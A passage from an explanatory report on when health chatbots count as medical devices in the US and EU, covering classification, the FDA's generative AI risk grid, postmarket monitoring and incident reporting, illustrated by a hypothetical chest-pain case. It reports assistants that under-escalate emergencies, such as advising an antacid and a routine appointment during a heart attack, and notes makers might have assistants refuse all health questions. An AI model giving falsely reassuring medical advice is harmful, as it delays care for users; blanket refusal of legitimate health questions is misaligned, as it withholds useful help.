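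The manufacturer's stated purpose therefore carries more weight in Europe. The regulation's introductory text excludes lifestyle and well-being software, and it excludes general-purpose software even when people use it in a health care setting. In *Brain Products v BioSemi*, a 2012 case about a system for recording brain activity, the EU's Court of Justice held that a product did not need certification as a medical device if its manufacturer had not conceived it for medical use. A careful label is not enough to keep a product outside the regulation, however, because the manufacturer's advertisements also count. If a company disclaims diagnosis in its terms of use but advertises early detection of heart disease, an authority can rely on the advertised purpose.

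MDCG 2019-11, revised in June 2025, explains how to apply the test to software. This non-binding guidance comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which the European Commission and national authorities work together. Its main steps are checking whether the software does more than store, transmit or simply search for data, whether it does so to benefit individual patients, and whether it has its own medical purpose.

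The assistant in the chest-pain conversation does more than search, because it composes an assessment from what the user told it. It also addresses one person's symptoms, unlike a medical atlas or a general treatment pathway. Whether it is a medical device would therefore depend on the purpose its manufacturer states.

The EU has no general exclusion for software that supports professionals' decisions. In *Snitem* (2017), the Court of Justice held that software that used a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses was a medical device, even though it did not act on the body. A tool for doctors that the US statute excludes could therefore need a notified body's assessment in the EU.

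### Four products

| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| UpDoc | Device, cleared in December 2025 | Would be a device, and needs separate European certification |
| RecovryAI's assistant | Moving through the device system; breakthrough designation in March 2026 | Would be a device on its stated purpose |
| ChatGPT Health | Disputed | Turns mainly on OpenAI's stated purpose and promotion |
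| Unbranded general assistant | Probably not a device without medical claims | Not a device while its maker offers it for general purposes |

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* (K253281) describes it as a prescription-only system. The health care provider chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the method for adjusting doses. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software calculates the next instruction from the provider's settings.

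The FDA cleared it by comparing it with the d-Nav System, an existing insulin management product with the same intended use. The clearance summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable" but describes software testing and studies of whether patients and providers could use the product safely. The clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, which requires the insulin dosing logic to stay deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

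According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced the clearance on 25 June 2026 and described the product as the first software device to use patient-facing large language models. Two weeks earlier, the Congressional Research Service had written that no generative AI device appeared to have authorization. The FDA's summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but never a language model, so the claim that the product uses one comes from the company. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, interprets the product as a conversational interface around a clinical protocol. On that reading, the clearance offers little precedent for an assistant whose model decides what advice to give. UpDoc's maker still has the full set of US postmarket duties, including for failures in the conversation.

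RecovryAI also accepts that it is making a device, which it describes as a physician-prescribed assistant for patients recovering from surgery. Becker's Spine Review reported in *3 orthopedic practices complete FDA AI study* (2026) that a 15-month study of 525 hip and knee replacement patients had reached its last patient by 31 July. The patients held more than 43,200 conversations with the assistant, about 82 each, and orthopedic surgeons independently reviewed them. RecovryAI planned to apply later in 2026 through the De Novo route, which is for new types of low- or moderate-risk device. The company can compare later use with the study's unusually large set of reviewed conversations.

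ChatGPT Health is the hard case to classify. OpenAI unveiled it on 7 January 2026 (McCarty, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*) and excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK from the initial launch. The product uses health records that users upload to help them understand test results, prepare for appointments and explore care options. By July, OpenAI was presenting a dedicated space called "Health in ChatGPT" (CBS News, 2026, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). OpenAI has said that the health feature is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

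Under the US test, the health branding and the use of personal records are evidence of a medical use, while the disclaimer is evidence against one. The decision-support exclusion does not apply because the users are patients. The wellness exclusion would not cover an answer about whether a user's symptoms need emergency care. OpenAI's better argument is that it intends the feature to explain and prepare, and that people who use it for diagnosis go beyond that intention. In Europe, the disclaimer would count for more, although an authority would also consider OpenAI's other promotional statements.

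An assistant with no health branding may give the same user an identical reply to the same question about chest tightness. Without the branding, the remaining evidence of a medical purpose is that the company knows people ask such questions and has trained the model to answer them. The FDA could cite both facts under the wording of its rule, but it has not routinely treated general assistants as devices. In Europe, the general-purpose exclusion fits this product closely. The company could still change the assistant's status in either jurisdiction, for example by advertising it as a way to find out whether symptoms are serious.

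### The dispute over disclaimers

*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, an essay from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that ChatGPT Health is already a medical device. It reasons that if the broad US rule lets the FDA consider actual use and product design, a company cannot avoid regulation by announcing a different intention. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their health, and many will use the health feature to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor. The essay treats OpenAI's failure to block such use as a design choice, and therefore as evidence of intent. One diagnostic function would then be enough to give the FDA jurisdiction, whatever else the product does.

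The argument is strong against the idea that a disclaimer settles the matter. The FDA's rule plainly allows other evidence, and the agency's 2026 guidance treats recommendations to patients as device functions. In the August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the agency also reasoned that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make directive advice less directive, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). (That point concerns risk. The discussion paper leaves open which functions are devices at all.)

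The essay's inference from missing guardrails to intent is weaker. A search engine also lets people look up symptoms, and its owner knows that they do. If failing to prevent a medical use were enough to show intent, the search engine would be a device too. OpenAI built ChatGPT Health for health and invites users to add their records, which is better evidence of intent than missing guardrails. The essay's reasoning therefore fits the health feature much better than an assistant that isn't branded for health.

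Courts have also read intended use more narrowly than the rule's wording suggests. The National Law Review, discussing the version in force before 2021, found that courts had, with very limited exceptions, determined intended use from the claims a manufacturer used to promote its product. The 2021 amendment added design to the rule, but the FDA cannot change how courts read the statute by amending its own regulation. The agency would therefore risk losing a case against a chatbot whose manufacturer makes no medical claims for it.

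The essay also argues that the FDA should be obligated to act, which would require a change in the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they cannot review the FDA's decisions not to enforce. A product can meet the definition of a device for years without the agency acting.

#### General information

Companies can reply that providing information about health is not a medical purpose. A textbook can describe the treatment of angina without being regulated as a device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) makes the related argument that the word "device" should not cover tools or functions outside the statutory definition.

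The reply works for a question such as what causes heartburn. It is harder to defend when the assistant knows the user's age, medicines and symptoms, and tells them that a routine appointment will do. In the earlier experiments on self-treatment, general questions led models to give advice for a particular person within three turns. An assistant can therefore begin a conversation by giving general information and end it performing what the FDA describes as a device function, without any change in the product.

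The FDA can assess a product's device functions separately from its other functions. In a conventional app, a dose calculator might have its own screen and code. A general assistant uses one text box and one model for everything, so it is hard to tell where the device function begins or which conversations the manufacturer should monitor.

#### Speech

One free-speech objection in the United States is that the FDA would be punishing a company for what it says about a lawful product. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court overturned, on free-speech grounds, a conviction for promoting a drug for an unapproved use. But courts have allowed the FDA to use a seller's claims as evidence of intended use, as another appeals court did in *Whitaker v. Thompson* (2004). Looking at OpenAI's statements to decide what its product is for would be closer to *Whitaker*.

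The other objection is that the assistant's answers are speech, so a rule about how it answers restricts expression. The law on this is unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was protected speech. Rules on reporting and record-keeping would be easier to defend than rules on content, since they don't limit what the assistant can say.

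#### Cost

If answering any health question made a general assistant a medical device, its maker might need FDA review for a model that it updates every few weeks and that people mostly use for other things. The maker might respond by having the assistant refuse health questions, which would remove good answers along with bad ones. The Chamber of Commerce warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would bear the cost of regulation, including suppliers of foundation models, but that does not make its concern invalid.

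This objection is more persuasive against full premarket review than against surveillance. A regulator could require a company to investigate serious complaints without asking it to prove every answer safe in advance. But the enforcement policies described above tend to drop reporting duties along with premarket ones, so a company that escapes review usually escapes surveillance too.

The FDA has received hundreds of comments on the discussion paper from patients, providers and companies, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. The Congressional Research Service notes that some people would stop regulating generative AI as a device and instead regulate it more like a health care provider.

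### Who the manufacturer is

If a startup builds a symptom checker on another company's foundation model and sells it under its own name, the startup is the manufacturer in both the US and the EU. Under the US reporting rules, 21 CFR Part 803, manufacturers include anyone who makes or assembles a device, and anyone who sets the specifications and has another company make it for them to distribute. Under the EU MDR, the manufacturer is whoever makes a device, or has it designed or made, and markets it under their own name or trademark.

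The supplier of the foundation model is normally not the manufacturer. US rules treat a component supplier as a manufacturer only when the component is a device ready for use. The FDA has kept this approach for generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished product, even when it runs on someone else's model. The supplier could take on its own duties if it marketed the model for triage.

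OpenAI supplies both the model and the product for ChatGPT Health, so responsibility would not need to be divided between companies if the FDA decided that the feature was a device.

A reseller can also take on a manufacturer's role. If a clinic group licenses an unbranded assistant, puts its own logo on it and tells patients to use it to decide whether they need an appointment, the medical purpose comes from the clinic group. The US rule on intended uses requires a seller who intends a new use to supply adequate labelling for it, and under the European definition, the name on the product indicates who the manufacturer is. A company that changes the intended purpose of an existing medical device would also assume the manufacturer's obligations under Article 16 of the EU MDR.

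Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that provider groups had urged the FDA to hold technology companies responsible instead of clinicians, arguing that the makers of these tools are best equipped to evaluate them. But "developer" can mean the startup that offers the assistant or the company that supplies its model. In the chest-pain case, the startup would have to investigate why its assistant kept recommending a routine appointment, and it might need the model supplier's help.

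## Deciding how closely an assistant must be watched

When an assistant is a medical device, the amount of surveillance the law requires depends on the device. In the US, a short list of duties applies to nearly every device, and the FDA can add more for particular device types or products. In the EU, every manufacturer must run an active surveillance system, and reporting requirements increase with the device's risk class.

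### What the FDA can already require

Besides device reporting and quality management, general controls include registering with the FDA and telling the agency about certain corrections and removals. These controls ensure that a company deals with problems it hears about. If the family of the chest-pain user complained, the manufacturer would have to evaluate the complaint. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rule has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that also requires companies to gather feedback from a product's use. The standard leaves the method largely to the company, so it does not specifically require anyone to read conversations that drew no complaint.

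Special controls, which apply to Class II devices, are more demanding. The FDA writes new ones when it authorizes a new type of device through the De Novo route, and every later product of that type must meet them. The statute lists postmarket surveillance and patient registries among the possible special controls. The FDA used this route in January 2024 for DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps doctors assess skin lesions for cancer. It required more testing after launch in patient groups that the original studies had barely covered.

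RecovryAI's planned De Novo application could therefore affect other companies. If the FDA made regular clinician review of conversations a special control for postsurgical assistants, later competitors would have to provide that review too. UpDoc's clearance gave the agency no chance to set such a requirement, because the company relied on similarity to an existing product.

Post-approval studies apply to Class III, the high-risk devices. The FDA can approve such a device on condition that the manufacturer keeps studying it, and can withdraw approval if the manufacturer doesn't comply. The FDA would put an assistant in Class III only if it decided that general and special controls were not enough.

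The remaining tool is section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA order surveillance of a particular Class II or Class III device. At least one of four conditions must hold:

- a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences;
- the FDA expects significant use of the device in children;
- the device is meant to stay in the body for more than a year;
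- the device supports or sustains life and people use it outside hospitals and similar facilities.

A symptom checker could meet section 522's condition on serious harm from device failure, and one popular with teenagers could also meet its condition on pediatric use. In 2015, the FDA used section 522 to make three manufacturers study how hospitals cleaned duodenoscopes, flexible scopes that had spread infections between patients. A comparable order for an assistant might require its developer to measure how often it advises people with chest pain to seek less urgent care than they need.

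The timetable suits a scope better than a language model, because a company could replace its foundation model several times before surveillance started. After receiving an order, the manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan and up to 15 months to begin surveillance. The FDA can generally require up to 36 months of it, or longer for devices used in children. Section 522 also doesn't cover Class I devices, and the FDA can make an order a condition of clearance or approval only under the condition on children. For other devices, it has to issue the order separately.

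### What the EU requires from the start

Rule 11 of the EU MDR classifies software by the harm that could follow from a decision based on it. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in Class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. A separate part of the rule covers software that monitors the body, and all other software is in Class I.

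Under Article 83, manufacturers in every class must gather and analyze data "actively and systematically" for as long as the device is in use. Article 84 requires a written plan, which under Annex III must include indicators and threshold values for reassessing benefits and risks, methods for investigating complaints, a statistical method for recognizing a significant increase in incidents, and a way to trace the devices affected. The plan must also include either a plan for postmarket clinical follow-up, in which the manufacturer keeps collecting clinical data on the device in use, or a justification for not having one.

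The manufacturer then has to report what it found:

| Class | Report | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|---|
| I | Surveillance report, which authorities can request | When necessary |
| IIa | Periodic safety update report | Every two years |
| IIb | Periodic safety update report | Every year |
| III | Periodic safety update report, which the notified body must evaluate | Every year |

A periodic safety update report gives the manufacturer's conclusions on benefit and risk, the main findings of the clinical follow-up, the sales volume and an estimate of who uses the device. For an assistant, the number of conversations would be a more useful denominator than sales. The regulation doesn't mention conversations, though, so a manufacturer could build a plan around complaints, published studies and app store reviews. The notified body would decide whether that is enough for a patient-facing assistant.

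In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to lighten some of these rules. Medical software would start in Class I and move up according to how serious the patient's situation was. Manufacturers of Class IIb and III devices would update their safety reports every two years after the first year, and certificates would no longer expire automatically after five years. The proposal would also stop the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act, including a separate monitoring duty, from applying directly to medical devices. An assistant that advises on chest pain would probably stay above Class I, but its manufacturer might go two years between safety reports. The present rules apply until the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, agree on a text.

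### The FDA's risk grid

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about scaling its requirements to what a device does. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency says it isn't proposing any policy change, and it leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it discusses.

Binding policy may take years. Covington points out that the FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. Meanwhile, the agency made policy through individual decisions, accepting the first predetermined change control plans in 2020. Early decisions on products such as RecovryAI's could likewise set policy for conversational assistants.

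The paper's central idea is a grid for sorting a device's functions. One axis measures how independently a function acts. Its four levels, from lowest to highest, are non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future heart problem; information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care; action under a professional's supervision; and autonomous action. The other axis measures how badly relying on a wrong output could hurt someone, from limited to severe.

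A product's place on the grid depends on both the seriousness of the condition and what the software does. According to Innolitics, the FDA puts advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid and advice about going to the emergency department for chest pain high, although the software only provides information in both cases. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

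In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The grid's first axis corresponds to probability because fewer people check the output as the software becomes more independent. The comparison works less well for patients using an assistant at home, where there may be nobody to check even simple information.

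The FDA is considering placing patient-facing functions higher on the consequences axis because patients are less able to recognize a wrong answer. The same reasoning could apply to generalists using software in a specialist's field. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), this reasoning resembles the independent-review test in the decision-support exclusion.

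#### Conversations that become directive

The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even without a word such as "should". "Your symptoms fit reflux, and people usually manage that at home" contains no instruction, but a worried user could reasonably take it as advice to stay at home.

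A conversation can also move along the axis as it goes on. The FDA is considering judging risk over the course of realistic conversations, according to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Under that approach, a manufacturer could not classify its assistant by a harmless opening question about indigestion if users predictably go on to ask whether they need a doctor.

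The pre-sale tests that the FDA sketches cover several of the multi-turn failures described earlier. Innolitics lists how long an assistant takes to escalate as a case evolves, whether it gives too much reassurance, whether it settles on a diagnosis too soon (premature closure), how well it performs in long conversations and whether it drifts outside the product's intended scope. These measurements would also give a manufacturer a baseline for surveillance.

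#### Errors in both directions

The FDA is considering both under-escalation and over-escalation for functions that advise people where to seek care. Sending too many people to hospital causes anxiety and unnecessary care, uses up resources and may lead users to ignore the advice.

Suppose an assistant holds 100,000 conversations about symptoms, and 1,000 of them involve an emergency. Its manufacturer makes the advice more cautious, which lowers under-escalation from 10% of emergencies to 5% and helps 50 people. If the change also sends an extra 5% of the other 99,000 to the emergency department, it causes 4,950 unnecessary visits, or 99 for each additional emergency caught. That trade-off might be acceptable for suspected heart attacks but not for sprained ankles. A manufacturer that tracked only missed emergencies would see an improvement in both cases.

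#### What the grid leaves open

The grid does not determine whether a function is a device, and it has no fixed relation to Classes I, II and III. The FDA has also not said how much testing or monitoring would apply to each position on the grid. But Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, thinks the grid probably offers insight into how the agency views classification and the limits of enforcement discretion. Manufacturers can use the grid to describe risk, but not yet to find out what surveillance they must do.

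### Trading evidence before sale for monitoring afterward

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at authorization in return for stronger monitoring. The monitoring could combine re-benchmarking, clinicians' review of sampled conversations and checks for drift.

Innolitics, which proposed such a trade at an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, argues that a premarket study tests one model version on one population, months before launch. Monitoring covers the product people are using and the failures nobody predicted. The consultancy sells services to companies that would benefit from cheaper authorization, but its point about the limits of premarket studies is sound. A manufacturer would need about 30,000 test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations,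 and a new model version could make the result obsolete.

The main objection is that monitoring finds a failure only after people have been exposed to it. The assistant in the earlier example has a million conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000. If clinicians review 1,000 random conversations a month, they have about a 9.5% chance each month of seeing a dangerous one. On average they would find the first after 10 or 11 months, by which time about 1,000 conversations would have included dangerous advice. Even then, one case might not convince the manufacturer that the assistant had a general problem.

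A staged launch would improve these odds. If the company limited the first month to 10,000 conversations and had clinicians review all of them, it would expect one dangerous conversation and have a 63% chance of finding at least one. RecovryAI's study shows that intensive review is possible at that scale, but it would be much harder for a product that launches to millions of people at once.

Leaving rare and late-developing faults to postmarket surveillance gives up little, because premarket testing misses most of them anyway. Common faults, however, can show up in a small test. One with only 64 emergency prompts was enough to reveal frequent under-escalation by ChatGPT Health. Leaving a fault like that for surveillance to discover would save the manufacturer very little work and expose many patients to it. Relying on surveillance is therefore easier to defend as an addition to solid premarket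 tests than as a replacement for them.

#### Whether the FDA could enforce its side

The trade also depends on whether the FDA can require the manufacturer to keep monitoring and can act on the results. Lenz thinks the postmarket ideas may need new legal authority, while the premarket ones appear to fit existing processes.

The FDA can make surveillance a special control, as it did for DermaSensor. Since 1997 the statute has also required the agency to consider whether postmarket controls could reduce the effectiveness data it needs to approve a Class III device. That provision doesn't mention safety, but an assistant that tells people with heart attacks to stay at home is both unsafe and ineffective. The FDA's authority is most limited for a product like UpDoc, which enters the market by comparison with an existing device. Unless that device's type already carries a suitable special control,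 the FDA would have to rely on section 522 or get new powers from Congress.

Another reason for doubt is that the FDA, in Lenz's experience, has been reluctant to authorize products while questions about effectiveness remain, even though its guidance on weighing benefits and risks already says postmarket data may allow this. Reviewers may have good reason to be cautious, since taking a product away from patients who rely on it is harder than asking for another study before launch.

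The FDA is trying something close to trading premarket review for monitoring in a pilot called TEMPO. According to MedTech Dive, a trade publication, companies in the pilot can collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorization requirements. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The pilot could produce evidence on whether monitoring finds problems quickly enough. There is little other experience because the FDA has authorized few, if any, generative AI devices.

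### What the comments asked for

The discussion paper received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a news report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The competing views differ on how much monitoring to require and on who should do it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose comment draws on feedback from device manufacturers, foundation model providers and health systems, supports a two-axis framework but wants the FDA to use it to manage risk and set evidence expectations, not as a new classification system. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise describe the same product differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the risk. For example, a company might remove the word "urgent" from its assistant's replies so that the assistant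 counts as non-directive.

The Chamber agrees that both kinds of escalation error should count, but it opposes treating patient-facing functions as riskier just because the user is a patient. It argues, for example, that a tool that gathers information for discussion at a future appointment is less risky than one that recommends an immediate change in medication. This distinction is fair, and the FDA's grid can already accommodate it. But it does not support treating a symptom checker as lower risk, because no professional reviews the assistant's advice before the patient decides to stay at home.

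The FDA had also asked how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions and others. The provider groups in Vaidya's report want technology companies held responsible. They have a strong case when people use an assistant at home, because only the manufacturer can see all the conversations. But a clinic may be the first to learn what happened to a patient.

In an earlier FDA consultation on how AI devices perform in real use, patients called for stronger postmarket reporting, medical groups said that reporting should be the manufacturers' job, and device companies opposed universal monitoring requirements, MedTech Dive reported. In an interview about the 2026 paper, Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, said he wanted greater oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not their makers market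 them for health. The FDA's grid cannot provide that because it applies only to devices.

The American Hospital Association (AHA) suggested that detailed monitoring plans, with extra controls where appropriate, could streamline clearance, according to 24x7 Magazine. In a letter to the FDA, the AHA also proposed that monitoring vary by device class, from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank concerned about the cost of surveillance, would limit it to AI that is both unpredictable and risky. That would still include a symptom checker built on a language model.

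The dispute over the FDA's powers predates the paper. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, thought the agency's existing tools were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its regulatory pathways.

### One assistant in both systems

To compare the two systems, suppose a startup offers the chest-pain assistant to the public under its own name to tell people how urgently their symptoms need care. The assistant does not book appointments or order treatment.

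On the FDA's grid, the assistant provides information that directs action, the second of the four positions. The consequences are severe because a wrong answer about chest pain could be fatal and users can't check the advice. Its reply about the causes of heartburn would rank much lower on its own. But a realistic conversation goes on to whether the user should see a doctor, and advice to make "a routine appointment" directs action as much as advice to call an ambulance does.

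This position doesn't determine the assistant's US class. If no similar device were on the market, the startup would probably apply through the De Novo route, as RecovryAI plans to. The FDA could then put the assistant in Class II and include surveillance in its special controls. The assistant would remain in Class III if the agency decided that such controls could not make it safe enough.

Rule 11, read literally, puts the assistant in Class III, because it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment and a wrong decision could cause death. The EU's guidance on software, MDCG 2019-11, has a table relating Rule 11 to the IMDRF's risk categories. The table places software that drives the management of a critical condition in Class IIb, because it has less influence on the outcome than software that diagnoses or treats. The startup would argue for Class IIb, and its notified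 body might disagree. Both classes require a safety report every year, but in Class III the notified body would have to evaluate each one.

A plan for Class IIb could look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Part of the plan | What the startup would do |
|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Assess whole conversations, and link repeat visits by the same user where privacy law allows |
| Records | Keep the messages, the final advice, the date and the version of every component |
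| Main indicators | Measure under-escalation among users with emergency warning signs and over-escalation among those without them |
| Thresholds | Investigate if under-escalation exceeds 3%, compared with 2% before launch, or over-escalation exceeds 15%, compared with 10% |
| Breakdown | Compare results by age, sex, language and length of conversation |
| Review | Have independent clinicians read a sample every week for the first three months, then every month |
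| Complaints | Put a reporting button in the chat and retrieve the full conversation for each complaint |
| Clinical follow-up | Ask consenting users a week later where they sought care and what the diagnosis was |
| Action | Name the person who can restrict the assistant or restore an earlier version, and set a deadline for the decision |
| Reporting | Update the safety report every year and include the number of users and conversations |

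The startup should set the thresholds before launch, when it doesn't yet know which results would be inconvenient. It also needs to define "emergency warning sign" to include signs spread across several messages. Otherwise, the main indicator could miss the user in the invented conversation.

The follow-up survey covers what happens after the user stops typing, when the logs end, but it has a serious bias. Someone who has died of a heart attack or is in intensive care will not answer a message from an app a week later, so the replies will make the assistant look safer than it is. The startup could reduce the bias by asking users at sign-up for permission to check hospital and death records, and by investigating further when someone doesn't reply after a conversation about chest pain.

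## Deciding whether a harmful conversation must be reported

Most of the startup's plan concerns patterns across many users, but vigilance covers single events. The company has less choice here, because it must report an event within a fixed number of days if the event meets the legal test. Under both US and EU law, whether and when it must report depends on what happened to the person, whether the device may have played a part and when the company found out.

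### The US test

The US test comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), better known as 21 CFR Part 803. A manufacturer must file a device report when it has information that reasonably suggests one of the following:

- its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury;
- its device has malfunctioned, and the malfunction would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again.

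An injury or illness is serious if it is life-threatening, permanently impairs a body function or permanently damages a body structure, or requires medical or surgical treatment to prevent such harm.

The phrase "caused or contributed" covers cases where the device may have been a factor, including through its design, its labelling or user error. A device can therefore work as its engineers planned and still contribute to a reportable injury. A malfunction is a failure to meet performance specifications "or otherwise perform as intended", and those specifications include every claim in the labelling.

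Information from any source counts, according to *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated regulations, as of June 2026. The manufacturer must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause. It can decide against reporting if its information would lead someone qualified to make a medical judgement, such as a physician or nurse, to reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute, but it must keep that information on file. Filing a report is not necessarily an admission that the device was at fault.

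The manufacturer normally has 30 calendar days to report an event after becoming aware of it. It counts as aware once any employee acquires information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. The limit is five work days if the event requires remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked in writing for such reports. For remedial action, the five days start when a manager of regulatory, scientific or technical staff, or someone who handles adverse events, learns that the action is necessary, whether from a single case or a trend analysis.

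Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient facilities must report a device-related death to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 work days. They must report a serious injury within the same period, but only to the manufacturer if they know who it is. They don't have to report malfunctions or investigate what they do not reasonably know. Doctors' offices are exempt, so a family doctor who hears that an assistant delayed a patient's care has no duty to report it. A hospital that hears the same thing might have to report it, but it is unclear whether the rule covers an app that the patient used at home.

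### The EU test

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), a non-binding guide to the EU MDR, divides the test for a serious incident into three conditions:

1. There has been an incident. Article 2 defines this as a malfunction or deterioration in the device's characteristics or performance, including use error due to ergonomic features, an inadequacy in the manufacturer's information, or an undesirable side-effect.
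2. The incident directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat.
3. There is an established, reasonably possible or suspected causal link with the device.

A serious deterioration can be temporary, and it includes a condition that requires a hospital stay. Indirect harm also counts, which is essential for a product that only gives advice. Such harm can result from what someone does, or fails to do, because of information from the device. The guide's examples include misdiagnosis, delayed diagnosis and absence of treatment.

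A manufacturer may have to report a conversation even if nobody was harmed. It must consider what might have happened in less fortunate circumstances, for example if no third party had intervened or if a more vulnerable patient had used the device. If it cannot exclude a serious outcome, it must report. It must also report when it is unsure whether the case is reportable, and it can later reclassify the case as non-reportable.

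Article 87 generally gives the manufacturer 15 calendar days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an "unanticipated" serious deterioration, and two days for a serious public health threat. A deterioration is unanticipated if the manufacturer did not consider the condition that led to it in its risk analysis. Any competent risk analysis for a symptom checker would include a missed heart attack, so the manufacturer would usually have 15 days if the patient survived.

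The Coordination Group has since revised its guide twice. According to Casus Consulting, the first revision reworded the answer on indirect harm. Kemp, in a diagnostics industry newsletter, lists only editorial changes in the second.

The reform described earlier, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would extend the 15-day limit to 30 days and keep shorter limits for deaths and public health threats. It would also widen trend reporting, in which manufacturers tell authorities about a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents. The increase would no longer have to involve risks that are or may become unacceptable.

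| | United States | European Union, current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Device may have contributed, with or without a malfunction | An incident may have led to a serious outcome |
| No harm has occurred | Malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurred | Incident might have led, or might lead, to a serious outcome |
| Company becomes aware | Any employee acquires the information | First employee or representative receives the information |
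| Usual limit | 30 calendar days | 15 calendar days |
| Death | 30 calendar days | 10 calendar days |
| Wider danger to the public | 5 work days | 2 calendar days |

### The chest-pain conversation under both tests

Suppose the startup sells its assistant as a medical device in both places. The user survives the heart attack with permanent damage to the heart muscle. On 2 March 2026, the user's daughter emails the support desk with screenshots of the conversation.

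Under the US test, the heart attack is a serious injury because it was life-threatening. The assistant may have been a factor in the injury, although it did not block the artery. At turn 12 it recommended an antacid and a routine appointment, the user stayed at home, and the delay may have increased the damage to the heart muscle. To justify not reporting, the startup would need a qualified person to conclude that the advice made no difference, which would be difficult on these facts. The startup does not have to decide whether the assistant malfunctioned. It became aware of the event on 2 March, when a support agent read the email, so the report is due by 1 April.

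The case meets all three EU conditions for reporting. It involves an incident because the startup offers the assistant to tell people how urgently their symptoms need care, and the assistant failed to do that for a user who had described an emergency. The user suffered a life-threatening illness after a delay in treatment, and a causal link is medically plausible. The report is due by 17 March. If the startup learned on 9 March that the user had died, the new 10-day limit would run until 19 March, but the report would still be due by 17 March.

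If the investigation found that a model update had made the assistant reassure hundreds of people with similar symptoms, the startup might have to withdraw the update and file a five-day report in the US. In the EU, the same problem could count as a serious public health threat, since the Coordination Group's examples include a high risk of exposure to disease in a specific patient population, such as cardiac patients. But those examples involve contagion, contamination and the like, so an authority would have to extend them to bad advice.

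### When the user recovers or ignores the advice

Both reports are due even if the user recovers completely, because the heart attack was life-threatening at the time and put the user in hospital.

Whether the startup must report is less certain if the user goes to hospital the next morning and doctors find only a strained muscle. The user has no serious injury, but the advice was just as bad, because the assistant could not have determined that the heart was healthy. In the EU, the startup should still report, since the same advice could have killed someone with a blocked artery. In the US, it would have to report only if the advice was a malfunction that would be "likely" to cause or contribute to serious harm if it recurred. Suppose that one in ten people with these symptoms has a cardiac emergency. A company could argue that harm is unlikely in any one repetition, while a cautious reviewer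 would say that it is likely once enough people receive the same advice. The rule doesn't specify which way to count, and the difference is large for a product with a million conversations a month.

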